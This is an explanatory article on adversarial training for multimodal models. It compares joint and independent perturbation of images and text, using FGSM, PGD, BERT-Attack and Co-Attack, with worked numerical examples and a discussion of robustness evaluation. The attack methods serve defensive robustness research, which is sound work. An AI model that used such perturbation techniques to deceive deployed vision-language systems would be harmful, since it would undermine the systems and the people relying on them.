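# Joint and independent perturbation of modalities in adversarial training of multimodal models

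## What does it mean to perturb modalities jointly or independently?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes several kinds of input, or modalities, such as an image and its caption, or the picture, sound and transcript of a video clip. Adversarial training is a way to make a model more resistant to deliberate tampering. During training, an algorithm alters each input, within set limits, to make the model's error as large as possible, and the model then learns from the altered input. When there are several modalities, the designer must choose whether to alter one at a time, all of them independently, or all of them in coordination.

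Papers on the subject often conflate the claim that training should alter every modality, because an attacker may alter any of them, with the claim that the algorithm should compute those alterations together. Training on altered images and altered captions may improve a model considerably even if the algorithm computes the alterations separately. So when a multimodal training method outperforms an image-only one, the result supports altering more modalities but doesn't test whether computing the alterations together helps.

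### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this weakness to neural networks behaving in a largely linear way on inputs with very many dimensions. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who shifts every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. With an average weight magnitude of 0.01, shifting each number by 2/255 (two brightness steps out of 255) raises the output by nearly 12.

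The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For images, researchers usually cap either the change to each pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) or the length of the whole change as a vector (the $\ell_2$ norm). For text, they cap the number of replaced words. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, allowed a change of 2/255 per pixel value in the image and one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, in the text. These limits have no common unit, so it makes little sense to compare the size of the image budget with that of the text budget. A fair comparison of two attacks uses the same image limit and the same text limit for each attack.

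Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's internals and a black-box attacker as one who can only use the system as an ordinary user would. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen answer. Adversarial training is normally white-box because the designer owns the model.

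White-box access makes gradients available. The gradient of the loss (the number that measures the model's error) with respect to the input gives, for every number in the input, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which moves every number by the full budget in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

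Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. For a simple linear classifier, this is exactly the worst change within the $\ell_\infty$ budget. For a deep network, it is an approximation based on the slope of the loss at $x$, but it is often good enough. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digit images altered this way, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25.

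Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

The operation $\Pi$ projects the input back into the budget whenever a step goes outside it. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss that FGSM would approximate poorly.

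### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Let $S$ be the set of allowed perturbations. Training then looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation, in brackets, is the attack, which finds the perturbation of each example that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on these perturbed examples. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each small batch of examples, the training program runs PGD against the current model, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. It then repeats the process with new attacks, because the old ones were computed against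 the previous weights.

If the inner maximum is small for every example, no allowed attack can succeed. That guarantee requires the true maximum, which no one can find exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, and the team concluded that gradient-based attackers would rarely find one with a much higher loss. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks in their tests.

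For an image $v$ and a text $t$ the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(v,t)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_v\| \le \epsilon_v,\; \|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon_t} L_\theta(v+\delta_v,\; t+\delta_t)\Big]$$

with one budget for each modality. (For words, $t+\delta_t$ is shorthand for a text with some words replaced.) Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, state their training objective in this form and then decline to solve it directly, because updating both modalities at once is hard and the computation is expensive. They point out that PGD only approximates the maximum for a single image too. That is true, but the reassuring evidence from 100,000 restarts concerns single images, whose pixels vary smoothly. It does not carry over by itself to a search that mixes pixels with words.

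The maximum here is taken over pairs of changes, one to the image and one to the caption. The most damaging image change may depend on how the caption was changed, and the way the model combines its inputs largely determines how strong this dependence is.

### Three ways of combining modalities

The simplest design runs a separate model on each modality and combines the results at the end. *Multimodal Classification via Modal-Aware Interactive Enhancement* (2024) describes this "late fusion" as summing or averaging the scores, or taking a majority vote. When the scores are summed, changing the caption does not change the image's contribution to the total.

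Another design compares the modalities. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and has one encoder for images and another for texts. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives a position in a shared space. The model outputs the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is near 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the training: CLIP takes $N$ matched pairs, computes all $N \times N$ similarities between their images and texts, and learns to raise those of the true pairs relative to the rest. The encoders exchange no information before the comparison, but whether a given shift of the image embedding lowers the similarity depends on the text embedding.

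Models such as ALBEF, introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021), mix the modalities most deeply. ALBEF also begins with separate encoders, but it then passes both sets of features to a shared six-layer encoder. In every layer, cross-attention lets each word's representation draw on the parts of the image relevant to that word. Changing a word can therefore change which parts of the image the model uses.

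Names for these designs vary. Zhang and colleagues call CLIP an "aligned" model and ALBEF a "fused" one. Li and Tang (2024), in *Multimodal Alignment and Fusion*, use "two-tower" for a model with separate encoders and a simple comparison, "two-leg" for one with a fusion network on top of separate encoders, and "one-tower" for one with a single network for everything.

### Why text needs its own attack

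An attacker can use gradients to make a pixel slightly brighter, but words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Although a program can compute a gradient for the numerical vector that represents a word inside the model, a small step along that gradient usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word.

Work on images and captions usually perturbs text with BERT-Attack, which replaces individual words. The method, introduced in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020), first hides each word of a sentence in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct answer drops. The words with the largest drops are considered vulnerable. The attack then uses the language model BERT to generate replacements that fit the context, and tries them one by one. If a replacement changes the model's answer, the search ends. Otherwise, the attack keeps the most damaging replacement and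 moves on to the next vulnerable word. On film reviews, the method cut a classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words. For image-text models, researchers adapt the attack to look for the replacement that moves the text's embedding furthest from its original position or from the image's embedding.

Limiting the number of words changed does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same. BERT readily produces antonyms as substitutes, so Li and colleagues had to use a synonym dictionary to filter them out of BERT-Attack's candidates for reviews. If a swap makes a caption false, lowering the caption's score is the correct response, not a model error.

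Other researchers perturb the embedding instead of the words. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) studies systems that recommend products from their pictures and descriptions. It adds a small change to each image and text embedding, with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 10% of the embedding's own. FGSM and PGD then work on text as they do on images, with little computation. However, there may be no real description that produces the altered text embedding, so this attacker may be stronger than a real one, who has to write sentences.

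### Five schemes, and one pair through all of them

The designer's options come down to five schemes. The table gives each in terms of the loss $L$ that the attack tries to raise.

| Scheme | Image change $\delta_v$ | Text change $\delta_t$ | The model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time | raises $L(v+\delta_v,\, t)$ | raises $L(v,\, t+\delta_t)$ | $(v+\delta_v,\, t)$ and $(v,\, t+\delta_t)$ |
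| Separate | raises $L(v+\delta_v,\, t)$ | raises $L(v,\, t+\delta_t)$ | $(v+\delta_v,\, t+\delta_t)$ |
| Shared-loss | follows $\nabla_v L(v+\delta_v,\, t+\delta_t)$ | follows $\nabla_t L(v+\delta_v,\, t+\delta_t)$ | $(v+\delta_v,\, t+\delta_t)$ |
| Sequential (text first) | raises $L(v+\delta_v,\, t+\delta_t)$ with $\delta_t$ fixed | raises $L(v,\, t+\delta_t)$ | $(v+\delta_v,\, t+\delta_t)$ |
| Explicitly coupled | as above, plus a term or budget that involves both changes | the same | $(v+\delta_v,\, t+\delta_t)$ |

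Suppose the training data contain a photograph of a cyclist with the caption "a woman rides a bike along the beach". An attacker tries to lower the similarity that CLIP computes for the pair. The perturbation budgets allow a change of up to 2/255 to each pixel value and a change to one word of the caption.

Under one-at-a-time perturbation, PGD alters the photograph against the original caption. Suppose this moves the image embedding away from pedal bikes and, by chance, toward motorbikes. Separately, BERT-Attack compares captions with the original photograph and replaces "bike" with "motorbike". The model then trains on the altered photograph with the original caption and on the original photograph with the altered caption, but never on both alterations together. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) train CLIP this way in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*.

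Separate perturbation computes the same two changes and puts them into one example. In this invented case the combined attack is weak, because the picture now looks like a motorbike to the model and the caption mentions one, so the pair may match better than it did after either change alone. Some separate attacks run the same risk because they ignore the other modality and only push each embedding away from its own clean position.

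Shared-loss perturbation changes both inputs at the same time, using gradients computed at the current perturbed pair for each step. Because this requires a gradient for the text, the attack perturbs the caption's embedding, and an $\ell_2$ budget replaces the one-word limit. Once the image embedding has moved toward motorbikes, the caption's gradient no longer points in that direction, so the text embedding moves elsewhere. This correction requires more than one step. If the attack takes a single FGSM step on the same loss for both inputs, starting from the clean pair, it computes both gradients at that pair, and the result is exactly the same as with separate perturbation.

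Sequential perturbation changes the caption first, for example from "bike" to "motorbike". PGD then alters the photograph to push its embedding away from the new caption's, without further revising the caption. Zhang and colleagues use this order in Co-Attack because their objective is difficult to optimise over discrete words but easy to optimise over pixels once the words are fixed. Waseda and colleagues, who also alter the text first, describe Co-Attack as starting with the image, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as starting with the text.

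Explicit coupling links the two changes in a way that the loss alone does not. The attack's objective may include a term that rewards the two changes for working in the same direction, with a weight that the designer sets. Or the two modalities may share one budget, so that a full-sized change to the photograph leaves nothing for the caption. A coupling term can also be added to another scheme. For example, when Co-Attack alters the image, it adds a term that measures the combined effect of both changes.

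Separate, shared-loss and sequential perturbation all address the full two-input min-max problem but differ in how well they search for its inner maximum. One-at-a-time perturbation solves an easier problem, in which the attacker may change only one input per example. A shared budget changes the set of allowed attacks. A coupling bonus changes the quantity that the attack maximises, which helps only if the bonus leads the search to a higher loss.

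The papers' terms do not match these categories. Zhang and colleagues use "independently" for separate perturbation, as do Zhou and colleagues when they describe attacks without interaction between modalities. Xian and colleagues use the same word for a baseline that, judging by their algorithm, is shared-loss perturbation, since both gradients come from one loss. "Joint" is also ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues use "joint training" of adversarial images and texts to mean that their one-at-a-time examples contribute to the same training run. So a result that "coordinated" perturbation beats "independent" perturbation could mean that sequential perturbation beats separate perturbation, or that explicitly coupled perturbation beats shared-loss perturbation, and evidence for one of these claims provides little evidence about the other.

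### Measuring robustness, and mismeasuring it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after an attack has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack works. The two add up to nearly 100%, but not exactly when they are calculated over different sets of inputs. In the film-review experiment, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 11.4%, so the classifier was wrong on 88.6% of all reviews after the attack. The attack succeeded on 87.5% of the reviews that the classifier had originally judged correctly.

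Both numbers depend on the attack as well as the model. Robust accuracy can only overstate true robustness, because a better attack might cause errors that the chosen one missed. In Zhou and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, the original CLIP, with no defence, scored 88.56% on clean inputs, 9.32% when PGD altered the image, and 11.65% when PGD altered the image and BERT-Attack altered the text. An attacker who may change both inputs can leave the text alone, so the true worst case must be at least as damaging as the image-only attack. The combined attack failed to find that worst case, so a defence tested only against such an attack has not been tested against the worst perturbations its budgets allow. Accuracy was also higher under the combined attack than under the image-only attack on two of the other three datasets, by smaller margins.

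Gradient masking overstates robustness more seriously. A model masks its gradients when they no longer point an attacker toward damaging inputs, though such inputs still exist. FGSM and PGD then fail, and the model looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Some had operations with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks built to get around these obstacles broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

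Adversarial training is not immune in every form, since a model can also learn gradients that point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- an attack with no budget limit still fails on some inputs;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
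- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

For multimodal models, the choice of text attack also matters. BERT-Attack needs only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it. When evaluators perturb embeddings with FGSM or PGD in both modalities, the whole test depends on gradients, so they also need to check the results with a black-box attack or a random search. Passing all five tests still proves little by itself. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases of masking, although researchers had begun to treat it as sufficient.

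## When does perturbing modalities separately miss the worst case?

Adversarial training can miss the most damaging pair of inputs in two ways. First, if no training example has both modalities altered, the model isn't trained against a large part of what an attacker can do. Altering both modalities in the same example fixes this, even if the algorithm computes the changes separately. Second, even when both modalities are altered, if the algorithm computes each change without regard to the other, the two together may do much less damage than the budgets allow, which only a better search can fix.

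### Coverage

If the horizontal axis is the image change and the vertical axis is the caption change, the attacker can choose any point in a rectangle, whereas perturbing one modality at a time covers only points on the two axes.

Suppose a classifier adds an image score to a caption score and is correct when the right answer's margin over the wrong one is above zero. On the clean pair the margin is 1.0, and the attacker can remove at most 0.6 through each modality. Altering one modality leaves a margin of at least 0.4, so the classifier is still correct. Altering both can reduce the margin to 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, which makes the classifier wrong. Because the modalities do not interact in this example, an algorithm can find the worst pair exactly by computing the two changes separately and then applying them together.

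For additive scores, single-modality results still predict the combined one, because the two losses of margin add up. If neither perturbation alone removes half the margin, the two together cannot flip the answer. Training on one perturbation at a time may even be enough to reach this point. The usual classification losses keep falling as the margin grows, so training continues to reduce the share of the margin that each perturbation removes, here 0.6, even after the model classifies every example correctly. If both shares drop below 0.5, the model is safe against the combined attack without having been trained on it.

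Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derived a general version for classifiers that have one encoder per modality and a linear layer on top, so that the scores add. Let $M$ be the clean margin over the nearest wrong class, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the fastest rates at which changes to each modality can alter the margin. Then no perturbation smaller than these radii can flip the answer:

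$$r_{\text{both}} \ge \frac{M}{\sqrt{\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2}}, \qquad r_{1} \ge \frac{M}{\eta_1}$$

The left-hand bound applies to an attacker who can change both modalities, and the right-hand bound applies to one who can change only modality 1. When the two rates are equal, the single-modality guarantee is about 41% larger. When modality 1 has a much higher rate, the two guarantees are nearly the same. These figures assume one $\ell_2$ budget for the whole input. If each modality has its own full budget, the combined attack can remove up to $\epsilon(\eta_1+\eta_2)$, and with equal rates the difference grows to a factor of two.

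Real models can be much more vulnerable to attacks on one modality than on another. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary audio-visual classifier on Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of short video clips, and attacked one modality at a time with PGD at the same $\ell_2$ radius. Attacking the picture lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 61.6%, while attacking the sound lowered it to 11.0%. Altered sound already accounts for most of the danger to a model like this, so examples with both modalities altered probably add little.

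Perturbing modalities separately misses much more of the worst case when the modalities are redundant. Suppose a system accepts an input when $\max(v,t)$ exceeds 0.5, where $v$ is the evidence from the image and $t$ the evidence from the text. Both start at 1, and the attacker can lower each by 0.6. Lowering either one alone doesn't change the score, since the other is still 1. Lowering both brings the score to 0.4, and the system rejects the input. A tester who altered one modality at a time would measure no loss of margin in either case, and adding the two losses would still give zero.

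A similar but milder effect appears in omni-modal language models, which take sound, images and text. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) reports experiments that swapped the sound, the image or both for those of another item and measured the change in a model's margin for answering "yes" to questions about audio. Swapping the sound reduced the margin less when the original image was still there to support the answer. The interaction between the swaps was −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.27), so swapping both reduced the margin by more than the two single swaps added together. In every configuration, however, the interaction was smaller than the effect of either modality alone. The experiments also swapped whole inputs, which may not behave like small perturbations.

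The same gap appears in mathematical guarantees. In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) write the attacker's options as a product of sets, one per modality, and point out that this product is not a ball (the set of all inputs within a single distance of the original). If an attacker may change 10 pixels of a camera image and 5 of a depth image, the smallest single limit that covers every such attack is 15 changed pixels across the two images, which also allows 15 changed depth pixels. A guarantee built for one input therefore has to cover attacks that the attacker cannot carry out, and in their experiments it did worse than one designed for several modalities.

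Their own method classifies many random subsamples of the input and takes a vote. If the attacker modifies existing elements, the winning class is guaranteed to stay the same when it leads the runner-up by at least $2(1-P)$ of the vote, up to small rounding corrections, where $P$ is the probability that a subsample contains no altered element. Each modality is subsampled independently, so $P$ is the product of the probabilities of avoiding the alterations in each modality. If that probability is 0.9 in each of two modalities, the guarantee requires a lead of 0.2 for an attack on one modality and 0.38 for an attack on both. A lead of 0.3 therefore guarantees safety against either attack alone but not against both together.

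Training on one perturbed modality at a time fits the threat exactly if the attacker can reach only one modality, for example because a car's camera and distance sensor are separate devices. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) studies that attacker on three tasks with three modalities each. Standard fusion models failed even though the two clean modalities could have given the right answer, and a three-modality model did not always do better than a single-modality model under the same attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022) also offers a theorem that, for some inputs, changing the sound alone or the picture alone is enough to break an audio-visual network. The theorem does not establish how common such inputs are.

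### Does training on both changes protect against one?

A model that withstands every pair of changes to two modalities also withstands every change to just one, because an attacker who may change both can leave one alone. This is the simple argument for always perturbing both modalities. It relies on training against the true worst case, and it guarantees only an upper bound on the single-modality loss, not the smallest possible loss.

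Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analyze a case where the difference matters. The target depends on information found only in source 1, information found only in source 2, and information found in both. A linear model can read the shared information from either source, so it can split the shared weight $\beta_3$ into any $g_1$ and $g_2$ that satisfy $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$ without changing its predictions on clean data. However, the split changes how much noise in each source degrades the predictions.

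With random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in one source, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(\|\beta_1\|^2+\|g_1\|^2)$ for source 1 and $\sigma^2(\|\beta_2\|^2+\|g_2\|^2)$ for source 2. Training with noise in both sources minimises the sum of these errors, which splits the shared weight evenly. Protecting against the worse source requires minimising the larger error instead. For example, suppose the private weights are $\|\beta_1\|=1$ and $\|\beta_2\|=2$, and the shared weight is 2. The even split has a worst single-source error of $5\sigma^2$. Reading 1.75 of the shared weight from source 1 and 0.25 from source 2 lowers this to about $4.06\sigma^2$, because source 2 already carries more private weight.

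The pair also tested an object detector that combines a camera with LIDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. They added heavy random noise and measured average precision, a detection score out of 100, on the easiest cars. One detector trained with noise in both sensors. Another trained with noise in one sensor at a time. At each noisy training step, it learned from whichever sensor's noise did more harm.

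| Training | Score with noise in the worse single sensor | Score with noise in both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 47.4 | 28.1 |
| Noise in both sensors | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Noise in one sensor at a time | 71.7 | 69.3 |

Training with noise in one sensor at a time worked better even on the test with noise in both sensors. Kim and Ghosh suspect this was because the fusion layer simply averaged the two sensors' features. With a fusion layer of their own design, training on noise in both sensors did better on the easiest cars with one noisy sensor, 74.2 against 68.2, and slightly worse on cars of moderate difficulty. The experiment suggests that broader training examples don't always give broader protection. But the noise was random rather than adversarial, so the detectors weren't trained against a worst case.

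Kim and Ghosh's appendix analyzes FGSM attacks on a linear classifier. An attack on source 1 removes a margin of $\epsilon(\|\beta_1\|_1+\|g_1\|_1)$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, an attack on source 2 removes $\epsilon(\|\beta_2\|_1+\|g_2\|_1)$, and an attack on both removes the sum. They conclude that if the private weights are reasonably balanced, training against attacks on both sources defends equally well against an attack on one. Their solution shows only that this training can produce such a defense. Suppose both private weights are 1 and the shared weight is 2. The combined attack removes $4\epsilon$ whether the model reads the shared information evenly from both sources or entirely from one, so training against it doesn't favor either model. But a single-source attack removes $2\epsilon$ from the even model and up to $3\epsilon$ from the other. In every case,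 a single-source attack removes at most $4\epsilon$.

### Computation: where coordination can pay

Suppose now that every training example has both modalities altered. Whether it matters that the algorithm computes the changes together depends on the shape of the loss around the clean pair. To second order,

$$L(v+\delta_v, t+\delta_t) \approx L + g_v\cdot\delta_v + g_t\cdot\delta_t + \tfrac12\delta_v^\top H_{vv}\delta_v + \tfrac12\delta_t^\top H_{tt}\delta_t + \delta_v^\top H_{vt}\,\delta_t$$

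where $g_v$ and $g_t$ are the gradients with respect to image and text, $H_{vv}$ and $H_{tt}$ describe how the loss curves within each modality, and $H_{vt}$ describes how the image's gradient shifts as the text changes.

Keep only the gradient terms and give each modality its own $\ell_2$ budget. The largest possible increase is

$$\epsilon_v\|g_v\| + \epsilon_t\|g_t\|$$

and the attacker reaches it by moving each modality along its own gradient. The best image change is the same for every caption change, so an algorithm gains nothing by computing the two together. With a limit on each pixel value instead, the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm takes the place of its length, and the problem splits in the same way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, arrive at the same kind of sum for any number of modalities, and use it to decide which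 modality should get more of the budget.

This formula does not depend on the angle between the two gradients. Xian and colleagues argue that when a recommender's image and text gradients point in inconsistent directions, the combined attack is weaker and adversarial training underestimates the worst case. With separate budgets, this weakening cannot occur at first order, so it would have to come from higher-order terms.

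The curvature terms $H_{vv}$ and $H_{tt}$ do not tie the modalities together either, since each involves only one change. That leaves the last term, $\delta_v^\top H_{vt}\delta_t$, which is the cross-modal term. Together with any mixed terms of higher order, it equals a quantity that anyone can measure by evaluating the loss four times:

$$I = L(v+\delta_v,t+\delta_t) - L(v+\delta_v,t) - L(v,t+\delta_t) + L(v,t)$$

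If $I$ is zero for every allowed pair of changes, separately computed changes are jointly optimal, provided each search finds its own maximum. Otherwise, the gain from a perfect joint search is at most the largest possible $I$ minus the $I$ of the separately computed pair. At second order, this difference cannot exceed $2\epsilon_v\epsilon_t\|H_{vt}\|$. Halving both budgets halves the gradient terms but quarters this bound, so a joint search can gain less relative to the gradient terms when the budgets are small.

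At second order, joint perturbation can improve on separate perturbation only if the cross-modal term $H_{vt}$ is non-zero, but a non-zero term does not guarantee a gain. For example, an additive classifier with two classes has a non-zero $H_{vt}$ because its usual training loss is a curved function of the total margin. But the loss rises whenever the margin falls, and the image change that reduces the margin most is the same for every caption, so searching each modality separately still finds the worst case.

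With three classes, perturbing each modality separately can miss the worst case even if the model is additive. Suppose the correct class leads classes B and C by 1.0 each. The image change can cut the lead over B by 0.6 or over C by 0.5, and the caption change can cut the lead over B by 0.5 or over C by 0.6. If each change is chosen separately for its largest cut, the image change reduces the lead over B and the caption change reduces the lead over C, leaving both at 0.4. If both changes are chosen to reduce the lead over B, it becomes 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the classifier is wrong. The loss is not additive even though the scores are, because the attacker needs only one rival class to overtake the correct one.

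Separate search also misses the worst case for the redundant score $\max(v,t)$. While the text evidence stays at 1, lowering the image evidence does not change the score, so a search against the clean text need not lower it far. The same holds with the modalities swapped. PGD on the common loss repeatedly lowers whichever value is currently higher and, with enough steps, brings both down to 0.4. The second-order formula does not predict this failure of separate search because the score has a kink where the two values are equal.

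A common loss helps only an attack that takes several steps. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, studied the corresponding effect among the pixels of a single image. They define the interaction between two pixels' changes as the extra effect of making both, averaged over which other pixels the attack has changed, and prove that to leading order it equals $\delta_a H_{ab}\delta_b$, the single-image counterpart of the cross-modal term. They also show how the interaction builds up. Without sign-taking or projection, the second step of a gradient attack with step size $\alpha$ moves the input by roughly $\alpha(I+\alpha H)g$, where $I$ is now the identity matrix. Splitting this into image and text parts gives the image's second step:

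$$\alpha\big(g_v + \alpha H_{vv}g_v + \alpha H_{vt}g_t\big)$$

The last term carries the text's gradient into the image's update. Separate search lacks it, because the text stays clean while the image changes.

Wang, Ren and colleagues prove, under the same simplifications, that multi-step attacks produce more interaction on average than a single step of similar total size. In their experiments on photographs, perturbations with more interaction also transferred less well to other networks. If the same holds for pairs of modalities, a tightly coordinated attack would be most useful against the model it was computed on. Adversarial training computes its attacks on the model being trained, but an outside attacker often has to use a different model.

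### A score that multiplies the modalities

Coordinating the perturbations gains little when the score is additive. The opposite extreme is a score that is the product of the two inputs. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) used such a task to check whether a model combines modalities at all. The label was 1 if the dot product of two hidden vectors was positive and 0 if it was negative. A linear model, which can only add the contributions of its inputs, reached 52.8% accuracy, close to guessing, while a small neural network reached 99.0%.

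Suppose the image and the text are both represented by the vector $v = t = (1, 0)$, so their dot product is 1. The attacker wants to make the dot product negative and can move each vector a distance of up to 0.8.

An attacker who alters only the image does best by shortening it to $(0.2, 0)$, which gives a score of 0.2. If the attacker computes the image and text changes separately, both vectors shrink to $(0.2, 0)$ and the score is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is still positive, so the attack fails. But the attacker could move the image to $(0.5, 0.62)$ and the text to $(0.5, -0.62)$, both within the budget. This flips the sign of the score to give 0.25 − 0.39 = −0.14, the lowest that any allowed pair can reach.

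The expansion, which is exact for a dot product, shows where the improvement comes from. Shortening both vectors lowers the score by 1.6 through the two gradient terms, but the cross-modal term, the product of the changes, raises it by $(-0.8)\times(-0.8) = 0.64$. The joint optimum lowers the score by only 1.0 through the gradient terms, but its cross-modal term lowers the score by a further 0.14. Compared with shortening both vectors, the attacker loses 0.6 on the gradient terms and gains 0.78 on the cross-modal term.

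Alternating between image and text does not find this solution. With the text fixed at $(0.2, 0)$, the best image is $(0.2, 0)$, and with that image fixed, the best text is again $(0.2, 0)$. Each change is the best response to the other, so the search stays at 0.04 however many rounds it runs. Sequential perturbation, which makes a single such round, ends there too. So does shared-loss PGD if it starts from the clean pair, because both gradients then lie along the horizontal axis and neither vector leaves it.

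A small random start is enough to escape. If the image vector starts one degree off the axis and the attack then optimizes the two modalities in turn, the best text tilts about 4 degrees the other way and the best image tilts about 15 degrees. The next two steps give tilts of 43 and 53 degrees, and later ones settle near 51. The score is negative after four steps and then approaches −0.14. PGD commonly starts from a random point inside the budget, so in this example an ordinary shared-loss attack finds the optimum without explicit coupling between the modalities.

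The gain from searching jointly rather than separately depends on the budget $\rho$. Separate search reaches a score of $(1-\rho)^2$. The joint optimum is the same for budgets up to 0.5 and $0.5-\rho^2$ for larger ones, so the gain is zero up to 0.5 and $2(\rho-0.5)^2$ after that. The joint optimum becomes negative only above a budget of about 0.71.

| Budget for each vector | One modality altered | Both, separate | Both, sequential | Joint optimum |
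|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| 1.2 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.44 | −0.94 |

At a budget of 0.4, the cross-modal term is still fully present, but the attacker would lose more than it gained by avoiding it. The random start does not help either, because at this budget each response tilts less than the one before and the vectors return to the axis.

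The budget of 1.2 is larger than the length of the vectors, so altering the image alone reverses its vector and flips the sign. When the two changes are computed separately, both vectors reverse and the reversals cancel, which makes an attack on both modalities weaker than an attack on one. Sequential perturbation avoids this cancellation because an attacker who has already reversed the text keeps the image vector's direction and lengthens it. The sequential attack still falls well short of the joint optimum.

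These budgets are distances in the space where the model compares the two inputs, and a limit on pixels does not translate directly into such a distance. An encoder may turn a barely visible change to a photograph into a large change in its embedding. Xian and colleagues limit embedding changes to 10%, which would correspond to a budget of 0.1 in the dot-product example. At that budget, coordinating the perturbations gains nothing. The comparison is only rough, because a real recommender has many users and additional layers.

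CLIP also divides each embedding by its length, so only rotation changes their similarity. With a budget of 0.8, each vector can rotate by up to 53 degrees. Rotating one vector that far lowers the cosine similarity of a perfectly aligned pair from 1 to 0.6. Rotating both in opposite directions lowers it to −0.28, but rotating both in the same direction leaves it at 1. When the embeddings start perfectly aligned, an attack on one modality works equally well in either direction, so separate searches choose their directions by chance. If the embeddings start slightly misaligned, the gradient points towards a larger angle between them, and separately computed changes are more likely to rotate them in opposite directions.

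### When separate changes cancel

Zhang and colleagues designed Co-Attack, the sequential attack on image-text models, because separately computed perturbations can cancel each other. In their example with ALBEF, altering the image alone changes the model's judgement from "the picture supports the sentence" to "the picture contradicts it", but adding an independently computed change to the sentence makes the attack fail. They call this a "1+1<1" effect.

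Their explanation is geometric. Each change moves the model's combined embedding of image and text in some direction. If the two moves have lengths $a$ and $b$ and the angle between them is $\beta$, the total move has length

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2ab\cos\beta}$$

Two moves of equal length add up to a shorter move than either one when the angle $\beta$ between them exceeds 120 degrees. Zhang and colleagues measured these angles on a visual reasoning dataset. Separately computed changes produced angles ranging from 0 to 180 degrees, while Co-Attack's were mostly below 90.

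This differs from the first-order result, in which no angle matters, because the attack maximises a different quantity. Many attacks on image-text models use no label and only push the embedding away from its clean position. The squared distance from that position is at its minimum, zero, at the clean input, so its gradient there is zero and its leading terms are quadratic. The cross-modal term, $2ab\cos\beta$, is of the same order as the others, so coordination matters even for small budgets.

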